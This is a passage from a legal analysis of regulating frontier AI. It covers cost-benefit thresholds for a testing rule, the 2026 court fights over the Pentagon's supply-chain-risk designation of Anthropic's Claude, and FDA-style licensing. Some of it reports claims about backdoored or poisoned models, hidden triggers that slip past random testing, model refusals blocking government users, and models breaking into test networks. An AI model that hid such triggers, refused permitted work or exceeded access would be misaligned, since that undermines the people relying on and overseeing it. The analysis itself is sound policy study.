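| 100,000 | $1.3 trillion | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.061 |
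| 1 million | $13 trillion | 0.0031 | 0.0041 | 0.0061 |

The result depends mostly on the death toll. Raising it from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the risk reduction needed to justify the rule a hundred times smaller, while choosing a discount rate of 3% or 7% changes it by less than half. The official value of a life has little effect, since using $12 million or $14 million would move the middle figure only to 0.33 or 0.29 percentage points. Discounting would matter even less for a nearer disaster. With one two years away, the reduction needed at 7% is 0.35 percentage points.

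The FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic risk is just over 50 deaths. To justify its cost by preventing events of that size, the example rule would have to cut their yearly probability by about 60 percentage points, which is possible only if such events were already more likely than not every year. The rule makes economic sense only as protection against a much larger harm, or against several kinds of harm at once. For a cyberattack that killed nobody but caused $50 billion in damage, the rule would have to cut the yearly probability by 0.8 percentage points.

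The $400 million cost estimate is also uncertain. In Section 3's example, the rule would delay or eliminate $8 billion a year in revenue. That figure overstates the loss to society, because developers would earn some of the revenue later and would save the expense of serving customers in the meantime. But if the true cost were $2 billion, the rule would have to reduce the probability of a disaster with 10,000 deaths by about 1.5 percentage points to justify it. The 2003 circular also requires a formal statistical analysis of the main uncertainties when a rule's economic effects exceed $1 billion a year.

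### Making the reduction believable

After calculating a break-even figure, the agency must still show that the rule would achieve it. This means showing that the starting risk is high enough and that the tests would remove enough of it. If the yearly chance of the disaster is only 0.2%, even a perfect rule cannot reduce it by 0.31 percentage points.

The agency could split the estimate into parts that people can check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts put the yearly chance of a disaster with 10,000 deaths at 2%, and that 60% of that risk comes from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose also that the required tests catch half of the dangerous models, that developers must fix the models that are caught, and that in 70% of those cases attackers can't use another model instead. The rule would then reduce the yearly probability of a disaster by 2% × 0.6 × 0.5 ×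 0.7, or 0.42 percentage points.

That is enough to justify the rule if the disaster is imminent. If the disaster is ten years away, the rule barely passes when the agency discounts at 3% and fails at 7%. The starting risk of 2% is a guess that no experiment can confirm, and if it were 1%, the rule would fail in all three cases.

Splitting the estimate shows the agency where to look for evidence. Researchers can measure how often tests catch a model with a known dangerous ability. Security agencies can report which models attackers use. The yearly chance of disaster will remain mostly a matter of expert judgment, so the agency should publish the range of the experts' answers as well as the average.

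Side benefits can make up some of the difference. If testing also reduced ordinary computer crime by $150 million a year, reducing the risk of disaster would have to justify only the remaining $250 million, and the reduction needed would fall to 0.19 points. In *Michigan*, the Supreme Court left open whether an agency may count such benefits. A developer would argue that a statute about catastrophic harm doesn't let the agency regulate ordinary fraud. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the statute.

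### Benefits without numbers

Courts do not require agencies to quantify every cost and benefit. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), two years after *Business Roundtable*, the D.C. Circuit upheld a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule that made more investment funds register with the commission. The commission hoped that better information would help it prevent another financial crisis. It could not put a dollar value on that benefit, but the court said the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable".

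The judges in the asbestos case were stricter. They accepted that unquantified benefits could tip the balance in a close case, but would not let them justify a ban whose measured costs far exceeded its measured benefits. The two decisions are fairly consistent, since a registration requirement costs much less than a ban and the asbestos statute required more of the agency. The example rule resembles the ban in what it forbids, so the agency should expect the stricter treatment unless Congress has said otherwise.

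Some scholars would go further when the worst outcome is terrible and its probability is unknown. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who headed OIRA under President Obama, has defended limited use of the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A homeowner who can't estimate the chance of a fire may still sensibly buy insurance. On this view, an agency can justify a fairly inexpensive precaution against a catastrophic and irreversible harm without estimating the harm's probability. Waiting for better data can also be riskier than acting, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after release.

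The main objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything. If an AI system killed everyone in the United States, the loss would be about $4.4 quadrillion, at $13 million for each of 340 million lives. That is more than a hundred times what the US economy produces in a year. A rule costing $400 million would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of that outcome by one in 11 million, and no test could show whether it did. The same argument would support a rule costing a thousand times as much if somebody thought it reduced the chance by one in 11,000.

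The method also fails at that scale. The $13 million figure comes from people trading small amounts of money for small changes in their own risk of death. It doesn't measure what a whole country would pay to survive, which cannot exceed the country's total wealth.

Maximin has its own problem, because caution can also lead to disaster. A delayed model might have found a flaw in a hospital network before an attacker did, or helped design a vaccine early in a pandemic. If the agency may imagine the worst case for releasing a model, a developer can do the same for withholding it, and maximin then gives no guidance.

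These objections are strong against a rule that rests on extinction alone, but much weaker against one that breaks even for a disaster as large as the evidence supports. The agency would do best to base its main case on a harm like a large cyberattack, for which it has evidence from tests and real incidents, and to describe worse outcomes without quantifying them, as a further reason to act. A judge who found talk of extinction fanciful could then still uphold the rule. Congress could help by stating that the agency may give extra weight to unlikely disasters. Judges would then review how well the agency applied the statute, rather than whether its attitude to risk was rational.

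### What delay costs

The largest cost of the example rule might be delayed progress, which is also hard to measure. Suppose a new model would help researchers develop a treatment that saves 5,000 lives a year, and the rule delays the treatment by two months. About 830 people would die who might have lived, a loss of nearly $11 billion. With this loss added to the $400 million, the rule would have to reduce the probability of a disaster with 10,000 deaths by 8.6 percentage points instead of 0.31, and it would almost certainly fail.

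Developers should have to support such a claim as carefully as the agency supports its own. The example assumes that delaying a model by two months delays a treatment by two months, although drug trials take years and researchers could continue with older models. It also assumes that the model turns out to be safe, whereas delaying a model that would have caused a disaster is a benefit.

The agency still can't ignore the argument, because the cost is plausible and commenters would certainly raise it. It could reduce the cost by giving medical researchers and security teams supervised early access and limiting how long the tests may take. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. If the whole $400 million came from an eight-week delay, cutting the delay to two weeks would lower the cost to $100 million, and the rule would break even with a reduction of less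 than 0.08 percentage points.

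## Two courts on the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

No court has reviewed a rule like the example, because no federal agency has issued one. But in 2026 two courts reviewed the Pentagon's conclusion that a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, created a risk to national security. A judge in California found the conclusion baseless and the reasons for it pretextual. Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel Pentagon decision under a different statute.

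Both cases concern government procurement. The formal decisions barred Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work on them, but did not keep it off the market. A buyer can reject a product for reasons that would never justify banning it. The Pentagon also complained that Anthropic restricted its model too much, whereas the example rule assumes that developers may restrict theirs too little. The rulings therefore offer only partial lessons for a safety rule. They matter here because the judges had to decide how much proof of a risk the government needs when nobody can fully inspect the model.

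### The ultimatum and the two designations

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could select and attack targets by itself.

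In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

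Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3 under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets him exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the heads of executive agencies a similar power over information technology. Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

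### Judge Lin's ruling on August 27

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the section 3252 designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Pentagon's administrative record as "slim". The whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Amodei. He dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the result and one day before Hegseth signed the formal determination.

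The memorandum mainly warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. It mentioned possible "backdoors", but nothing in the record explained how one would work. Anthropic's executives testified in writing that the company hands over a finished model that does not change by itself, and that the company cannot reach, alter or shut it down afterward. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government did not dispute any of this.

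The government kept changing its explanation. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The government distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers by a loss of trust, which the memorandum linked to the company's statements in the press.

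Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth signed a statement that none were available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The Pentagon's regulations also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it.

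Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, that the Pentagon had not followed required procedures, and that the designation was arbitrary under the *State Farm* test. She also found signs that the government's stated reason was a pretext.

The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. The Supreme Court held that the evidence could reasonably support adding the question, but it sent the decision back because the voting-rights explanation appeared contrived. An agency with enough evidence can therefore still lose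 if it gives a false reason.

Pretext is difficult to prove because courts normally judge an agency by its stated reasons, not its officials' private motives. Officials are also allowed to prefer an outcome before they study it, as the government argued by citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022). Lin replied that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision, whereas Michael had produced his analysis in one business day. The rest of the record covered several years of work with Anthropic and contained no documented supply chain concerns.

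The government's other actions fit poorly with the danger it described. At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defense. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Continuing to negotiate and seeking a new contract are easier to explain if the government disliked Anthropic's terms than if it suspected the company of sabotage.

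Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the government had violated due process by acting without first giving the company notice of the accusations and a chance to answer them. She granted vacatur and a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorized it.

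### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on September 25

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under section 4713. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude created a national security risk covered by the statute. It relied on three facts:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. It has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution", a set of principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy.
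- On more than one occasion, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

Details in Lin's order make the second and third facts look weaker. The refusals she describes happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and it supplies a separate version to national security users. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation while talking with a software vendor. The record did not reveal the executive's concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

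The majority's first fact is harder to answer, because a commander who relies on a model can't easily predict when its trained-in principles will make it refuse an order, even if its developer is honest. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* similarly argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Unpredictable refusals are a more believable worry than a secret backdoor, and a sensible reason for a military buyer to choose another supplier. But the worry is not specific to Anthropic, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests.

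The majority still had to fit this worry into the statutory definition. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that these terms all describe hostile conduct. The majority disagreed, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The statute therefore applied because of "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

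Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, because Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a product. On the majority's reading, she objected, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. (The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports her view the wrong way around, stating that Anthropic did fall within the definition.)

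Her objection is serious because software licenses routinely limit what customers may do, and the majority's definition could cover many of them. The statute's other requirements would still offer some protection, since an agency head must find the exclusion necessary to protect national security. But if courts mostly defer to the agency on that finding, the definition is the main remaining limit.

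### Where the courts differed

The table compares Lin's ruling with the D.C. Circuit majority's.

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kind of conduct | Covert sabotage or subversion | Any control that could deny or disrupt the product's use, whatever the motive |
| Evidence that mattered most | A memorandum whose main technical claim the Pentagon had stopped defending | Claude's built-in restrictions, past refusals and the dispute over a military operation |
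| Prediction about national security | Deserves deference, but needs some articulable basis | Deserves "more deference" than usual |
| Reason for the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Had to come before the decision | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

### How much the wording explains

The government and Anthropic agreed that the two designations were legally separate. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) called section 3252 a different statutory authority. After Lin's ruling, the government told the same court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

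The statutes have important differences in whose acts they cover and how they describe those acts. Section 3252 covers acts by an "adversary", meaning an enemy or opponent, so Lin could ask what made an American supplier with a security clearance an adversary. Section 4713 covers acts by "any person", so Katsas did not have to ask that question. Section 3252 also ends its list of harmful acts with "otherwise subvert", which few people would use to describe an openly stated contract term. Section 4713 uses "otherwise manipulate", which can describe an act done without ill will, such as a technician manipulating a control panel.

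But Henderson applied the statute with the broader words and still reached much the same conclusion as Lin. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and this list starts with "sabotage", which suggests malice. However, "extract data" does not imply malice, and "maliciously" would be unnecessary if every act on the list already required it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when the law's history shows which threats Congress had in mind. The text alone supports either reading, so the history should probably have counted for more.

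If the courts had exchanged statutes, Lin could not have relied on the word "adversary". But section 4713 also requires a written determination that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and her finding of pretext did not depend on either statute's definition. Katsas and Rao would have had more trouble under section 3252, because a company that announces its limits in advance is not obviously a saboteur. The difference in wording therefore explains much of the courts' disagreement about what a supply chain risk is, but little of their disagreement about evidence and motive.

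### Different evidence for different risks

Both courts considered the Pentagon's reasons from early March and Anthropic's descriptions of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied largely on an under secretary's memorandum for the Pentagon's reasons. Lin also had statements from Anthropic about how the military tests the company's models, and she allowed Michael's "very close" email as further evidence of pretext.

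The larger difference was that the courts examined different risks. Lin mainly asked whether Anthropic might secretly interfere with Claude, and the Pentagon had no evidence that it would or could. The majority asked whether Claude might fail to do what the military wanted, and Anthropic's own account of Claude's training was evidence that it might. Lin saw the training as one of several safeguards that make Claude more reliable, but the majority saw it as a source of refusals.

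An agency writing the example rule could repeat the Pentagon's mistake by describing a more dramatic danger than its evidence supports. If tests show that a model often breaks into simulated networks, the agency should base its finding on that result. If it adds, without evidence, that developers may be hiding dangerous abilities, it makes the rule easier to challenge.

### Deference to national security predictions

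Judges defer to predictions about national security because officials have expertise and secret information that courts lack, and because mistakes can have severe consequences. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach designated terrorist organizations how to settle disputes peacefully. The government predicted that even this help could support violence. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 6–3 and did not require the government to prove every step from the teaching to violence. But it warned, in a passage Lin quoted, that national security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role".

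Lin accepted that courts owe the Pentagon deference. She ruled against the Pentagon because it gave no articulable reason to suspect sabotage, so there was no reasoned prediction to defer to. The D.C. Circuit majority considered a different prediction, which had some factual support. On this point, the two approaches are easier to reconcile than the results suggest. Both let the government act on incomplete evidence, but Lin required officials to explain how they got from the evidence to the prediction.

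The military setting probably strengthened the government's position in Washington. In April, the same three appeals judges had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. In their order, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

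A civilian agency could not count on the same treatment. A judge would probably defer to much of the Commerce Department's reasoning if it found that frontier models help foreign spies break into defense networks, but would have little reason to defer if the department cited "national security" to support a rule about faulty medical advice. Officials also have more time to collect evidence for a permanent rule on private companies than for a decision about which software to use in a war.

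### Disagreement about motive and notice

The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and differences between the statutes can't explain the disagreement. The majority's argument, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on timing. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon kept working with it. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay about AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

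Lin answered that the two restrictions weren't new either. The Pentagon had accepted them for two years, and first threatened the designation after the dispute became public. She also relied on Hegseth's announcement, which condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum, which counted the company's public statements as part of the risk. The majority thought such remarks seldom help a court decide whether an official's action is lawful, and noted that Hegseth's announcement also discussed the contract.

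Timing cannot show whether Anthropic was excluded for its speech or for refusing the contract, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism. When the evidence fits both explanations, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose, so the outcome depends heavily on which side has that burden. Lin required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor, and then the government to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. The majority said that Anthropic had to prove its speech caused the exclusion.

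The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 ruling in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese company. The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company". Section 4713 expressly lets an agency head delay notice for an urgent national security interest, which may help explain why Anthropic lost on this point in the D.C. Circuit. But a statute cannot override the Constitution, and Lin found no emergency in the California case.

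Advance notice is less of an issue for the example rule, since notice and comment would give every developer a chance to respond. It would become an issue again if the agency singled out one company, for example by announcing that the company's new model was too dangerous to release before the company had seen the test results.

### Rehearing and appeal

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which the D.C. Circuit's full bench would hear the case instead of a panel of three. The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would likely agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The prediction is plausible, but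 three cases are little evidence.

In April the government appealed Lin's earlier order temporarily blocking the designation. The parties then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No appeal from her August ruling seems to have been publicly reported by early December 2026.

Neither court has to follow the other, and the two rulings can coexist in the meantime. The Pentagon may exclude Claude under section 4713, but it may not rely on the section 3252 designation or bar its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

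### Proving a risk from an opaque model

Nobody can yet read a large model's weights and list everything it might do. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. That concession hurt the Pentagon's case, which singled out one supplier. The same concession would matter less for the example rule, which covers every model above the threshold.

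Opacity alone is still weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because it shows only that officials don't know how the model will behave. A buyer can reasonably refuse a product because of that uncertainty, but a regulator that bars a product from the whole market usually needs a finding of danger, which OSHA lacked in the *Benzene* case.

An agency that relies too heavily on a model's opacity also undermines its own tests. The government suggested that Claude might contain hard-to-detect flaws, and Lin asked why the Pentagon's existing tests would miss them. If the agency behind the example rule argued that no test can reveal what a model will do, a developer would ask why its model must pass one before release. Claiming that tests reveal everything would also cause trouble for the agency, because the developer could then present a good result as proof of safety.

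The defensible position is between the two. An agency can treat a dangerous test result as good evidence of danger, but a clean result as only limited evidence of safety, because tests detect common failures better than rare ones. If a model behaves safely in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time in similar conditions. But if a hidden instruction makes the model misbehave on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of finding it. The agency should also explain which failures its tests are likely to find.

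Evidence about a model's behavior is more persuasive when it comes from the version that people will use. The refusals at the health agency involved a commercial model, so they were poor evidence about the model Anthropic supplied to the military. The same objection applies to a safety agency that tests models only with their safeguards off.

Distrust of the developer is a poor substitute for evidence about the model. An agency may consider a company's relevant conduct, such as a record of concealing failed tests, but it should not treat criticism of the agency as a sign of danger. Doing so raises a First Amendment problem, and such criticism is almost no evidence of what a model can do.

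The wording of section 4713 also lowered the proof required, much as "endanger" did in *Ethyl*. The section covers a "risk" that someone "may" interfere with a product, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic would probably do so.

Officials can also damage a well-supported rule by announcing it too early. Suppose the President posts that a developer is reckless and that its next model "will never be released", and the agency produces its risk analysis the following Monday. Even if the analysis is good, the developer will cite *Department of Commerce* and argue that officials wrote it to justify a decision already made. A proposal is much harder to attack this way if it follows months of testing and the agency revises it in response to comments.

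## Legal routes that lighten the agency's burden

The government can lawfully regulate frontier models before an agency can prove they are dangerous. Congress can make developers prove safety before release. The agency can demand information instead of blocking release, because a duty to report is easier to justify than a ban. Officials can also use emergency or national security powers, though some of these powers save time without reducing the proof required.

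| Route | Proof the government needs | Time | Main risk in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| License required by Congress | None for the general ban; for each refusal, a reasonable finding that the developer's evidence falls short | Years to pass a law and write criteria, then months per model | Unequal treatment of applicants; free speech |
| Disclosure or reporting rule | A good reason to want the information | Usually a year or more | Compelled speech |
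| Emergency rule without advance comment | Evidence of an urgent danger | Days or weeks | High, if the evidence is thin |
| Military or foreign affairs rule | A real connection to those functions | Weeks | High, for a rule about domestic products |
| Defense Production Act rule | A defense need that the Act covers | About two months, or less if urgent | High, because the Act probably doesn't cover safety licensing |
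| Export control | Whatever persuades the officials in charge | Weeks | Low for exports, but domestic release is outside the law |

### Making the developer prove safety

In September 1960 a drug company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. She could not have proved that the drug caused birth defects, because nobody had yet made the connection. By the time doctors did, in late 1961, thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies abroad. Kelsey was able to keep it off the US market because a 1938 law required companies to show that new drugs were safe.

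Under the drug law, which Congress strengthened in 1962, the FDA must refuse a new drug if the company's tests don't show that it is safe, if there is too little information to tell, or if the company lacks "substantial evidence" that it works. In this law, "substantial evidence" refers to the company's proof, which must come from adequate and well-controlled studies, and not to how closely a court reviews the agency.

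The FDA's test for new tobacco products would suit a general-purpose AI model better than its test for drugs, which judges safety for the uses on the label. Under a 2009 law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025), the FDA must deny a tobacco application if there is a "lack of a showing" that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who don't use the product. A similar test for AI could count harm to cyberattack victims who had never used the model.

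The FDA extended the tobacco law to e-cigarettes in 2016. By the September 2020 deadline, companies had applied to sell more than 6 million products. Two of the companies made sweet-flavored liquids. Because sweet flavors attract teenagers, the FDA wanted strong evidence that these products did more than tobacco-flavored ones to help adult smokers switch from cigarettes. The companies did not supply it, so in 2021 the FDA refused their applications without having to prove that the products had harmed anyone.

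The companies argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. The agency had said in its guidance that it did not expect long-term studies. But in July 2021 it wrote in an internal memorandum that an application would probably fail without either a randomized trial or a study that followed users over time. A month later the FDA replaced that memorandum with one that allowed other reliable evidence. The full Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies.

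In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed most of that ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices found the refusals sufficiently consistent with the guidance. The statute did not require the FDA to specify in advance exactly which comparison would be good enough, so the agency could develop that standard as it decided applications. Justice Sotomayor added that the FDA had reasonably given companies "some flexibility as to the forms of evidence" (quoted in Howe, 2025, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*).

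An AI agency would benefit from the same freedom, because it could not predict every useful test years ahead.

### Reactors and aircraft

Nuclear law divides the proof into stages. Before a reactor operates, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that it will adequately protect public health and safety, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. In 1956 the commission's predecessor let a company start building an experimental reactor near Detroit while some safety questions were still open. Labor unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 because the company would need a second, firmer finding of safety before it could run the reactor. The reactor later received its operating license, and some of its fuel melted in 1966.

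A similar AI law could let a developer train a model while safety questions remained open, but require answers before release. That would protect the public only from released models, not from accidents during testing, such as the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design once and separately approves the manufacture of copies, as Mark and Scher explain. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the FAA's safety standards. If a design has unusual features that the standards don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. An AI agency would often need that power. Approving a design once also suits software, since every copy of a model is identical until someone modifies it.

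Aviation also shows the risk of an agency depending on the applicant for evidence. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators found that Boeing had not given regulators important information about a flight-control system. An AI agency would therefore need engineers who could find errors in a developer's tests, even if the developer had the burden of proof.

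### How the court's question changes

Suppose a statute bars release unless the developer shows, with 95% confidence, that its model completes a specified attack in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. The developer reports 300 attempts and no successes.

1. The agency compares the report with the criterion. Three hundred failed attacks are enough to show a success rate below 1 in 100, but not below 1 in 1,000. Even a model that succeeded once in 200 attempts on average would have a 22% chance of failing all 300.
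2. The agency refuses approval and explains what is missing. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.
3. The developer sues. The judge asks whether the agency reasonably found the developer's proof lacking, not whether the model is dangerous, so the agency probably wins.

Suppose instead that the statute lets the agency ban a model only after proving that its success rate is above 1 in 1,000. The same 300 attempts would give the agency no evidence for a ban, so the developer would win. In both cases, nobody knows whether the model is safe, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

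The extra testing does not have to be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network cost $168, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about $500,000.

The example rule already requires each developer to prove that its model is safe enough, but an agency can't avoid proving danger just by writing its rule that way. If its statute allows only rules against "unreasonable risk", the agency must show that untested models above the threshold pose such a risk before it can require proof of safety from developers.

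If Congress itself bans unapproved release, the agency doesn't need to make that first finding. Courts also demand very little evidence from Congress when it regulates business. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a cable television case, the Supreme Court said such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could therefore require licenses to guard against a danger that an agency could not yet prove, unless the law restricted speech or another right that courts protect more strictly.

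### What the government must still do

A licensing statute limits the reasons for which an agency can refuse a model. If Congress wrote a test about catastrophic harm, the agency could not refuse a model for giving poor tax advice.

The agency must also set criteria that serve the statute's purpose and that developers can meet. No series of tests can prove that a model will never misbehave, so demanding such proof would amount to a permanent ban. Nuclear regulations require "reasonable assurance" of safety. Congress could use similar wording for AI, and the agency could express that standard numerically, as in the 1-in-1,000 criterion.

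Applicants are entitled to consistent treatment. If the agency approved one company's model after 300 clean attempts, it would have to explain why a competitor's similar model needed 3,000. The agency may raise its standards as it learns more, but under the "change-in-position" doctrine the Court applied in *Wages and White Lion*, it must give good reasons for the change. An agency that expects its standards to rise should say so in its guidance from the start.

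The FDA did make one mistake. It told companies that their plans for keeping products away from teenagers were important, then refused the applications without reading the plans. The agency no longer disputed this error by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, which sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to decide whether the error was harmless. An AI agency would make a similar mistake if it asked developers to describe their safeguards and then judged the models without considering those safeguards. The Court also left open whether the FDA should have set its requirements through notice and comment, so an AI agency would be safer if its statute settled that question.

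A refusal may bring lawsuits from companies other than the applicant. The tobacco law lets "any person adversely affected" sue, and in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds* (2025) the Supreme Court held 7–2 that this includes shops that would have sold the product. The Congressional Research Service expects manufacturers to join with retailers to sue in the Fifth Circuit, which has been the most favorable court for them. If an AI statute used the same words, a California developer might join with a Texas customer to sue there.

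Free speech law could put part of the burden back on the government. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers write and the text people produce with models, but not the weights, though the Supreme Court has decided none of these questions. If a court did treat releasing a model as speech, requiring a license would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. In a line of cases that began with film censorship, the Court has required such systems to have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and has put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. The agency might then no longer be able to refuse a license just because the developer hadn't proved its model safe. These safeguards don't apply if the license is content-neutral, meaning it doesn't depend on what anyone says. A test of whether a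 model breaks into a network on its own is easier to defend as content-neutral than a test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen. To defend the pathogen test, the government might have to show that the restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Congress should therefore set short deadlines, allow quick appeals and have the agency keep its own evidence of danger, even if the developer has the main burden.

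### Asking for information instead

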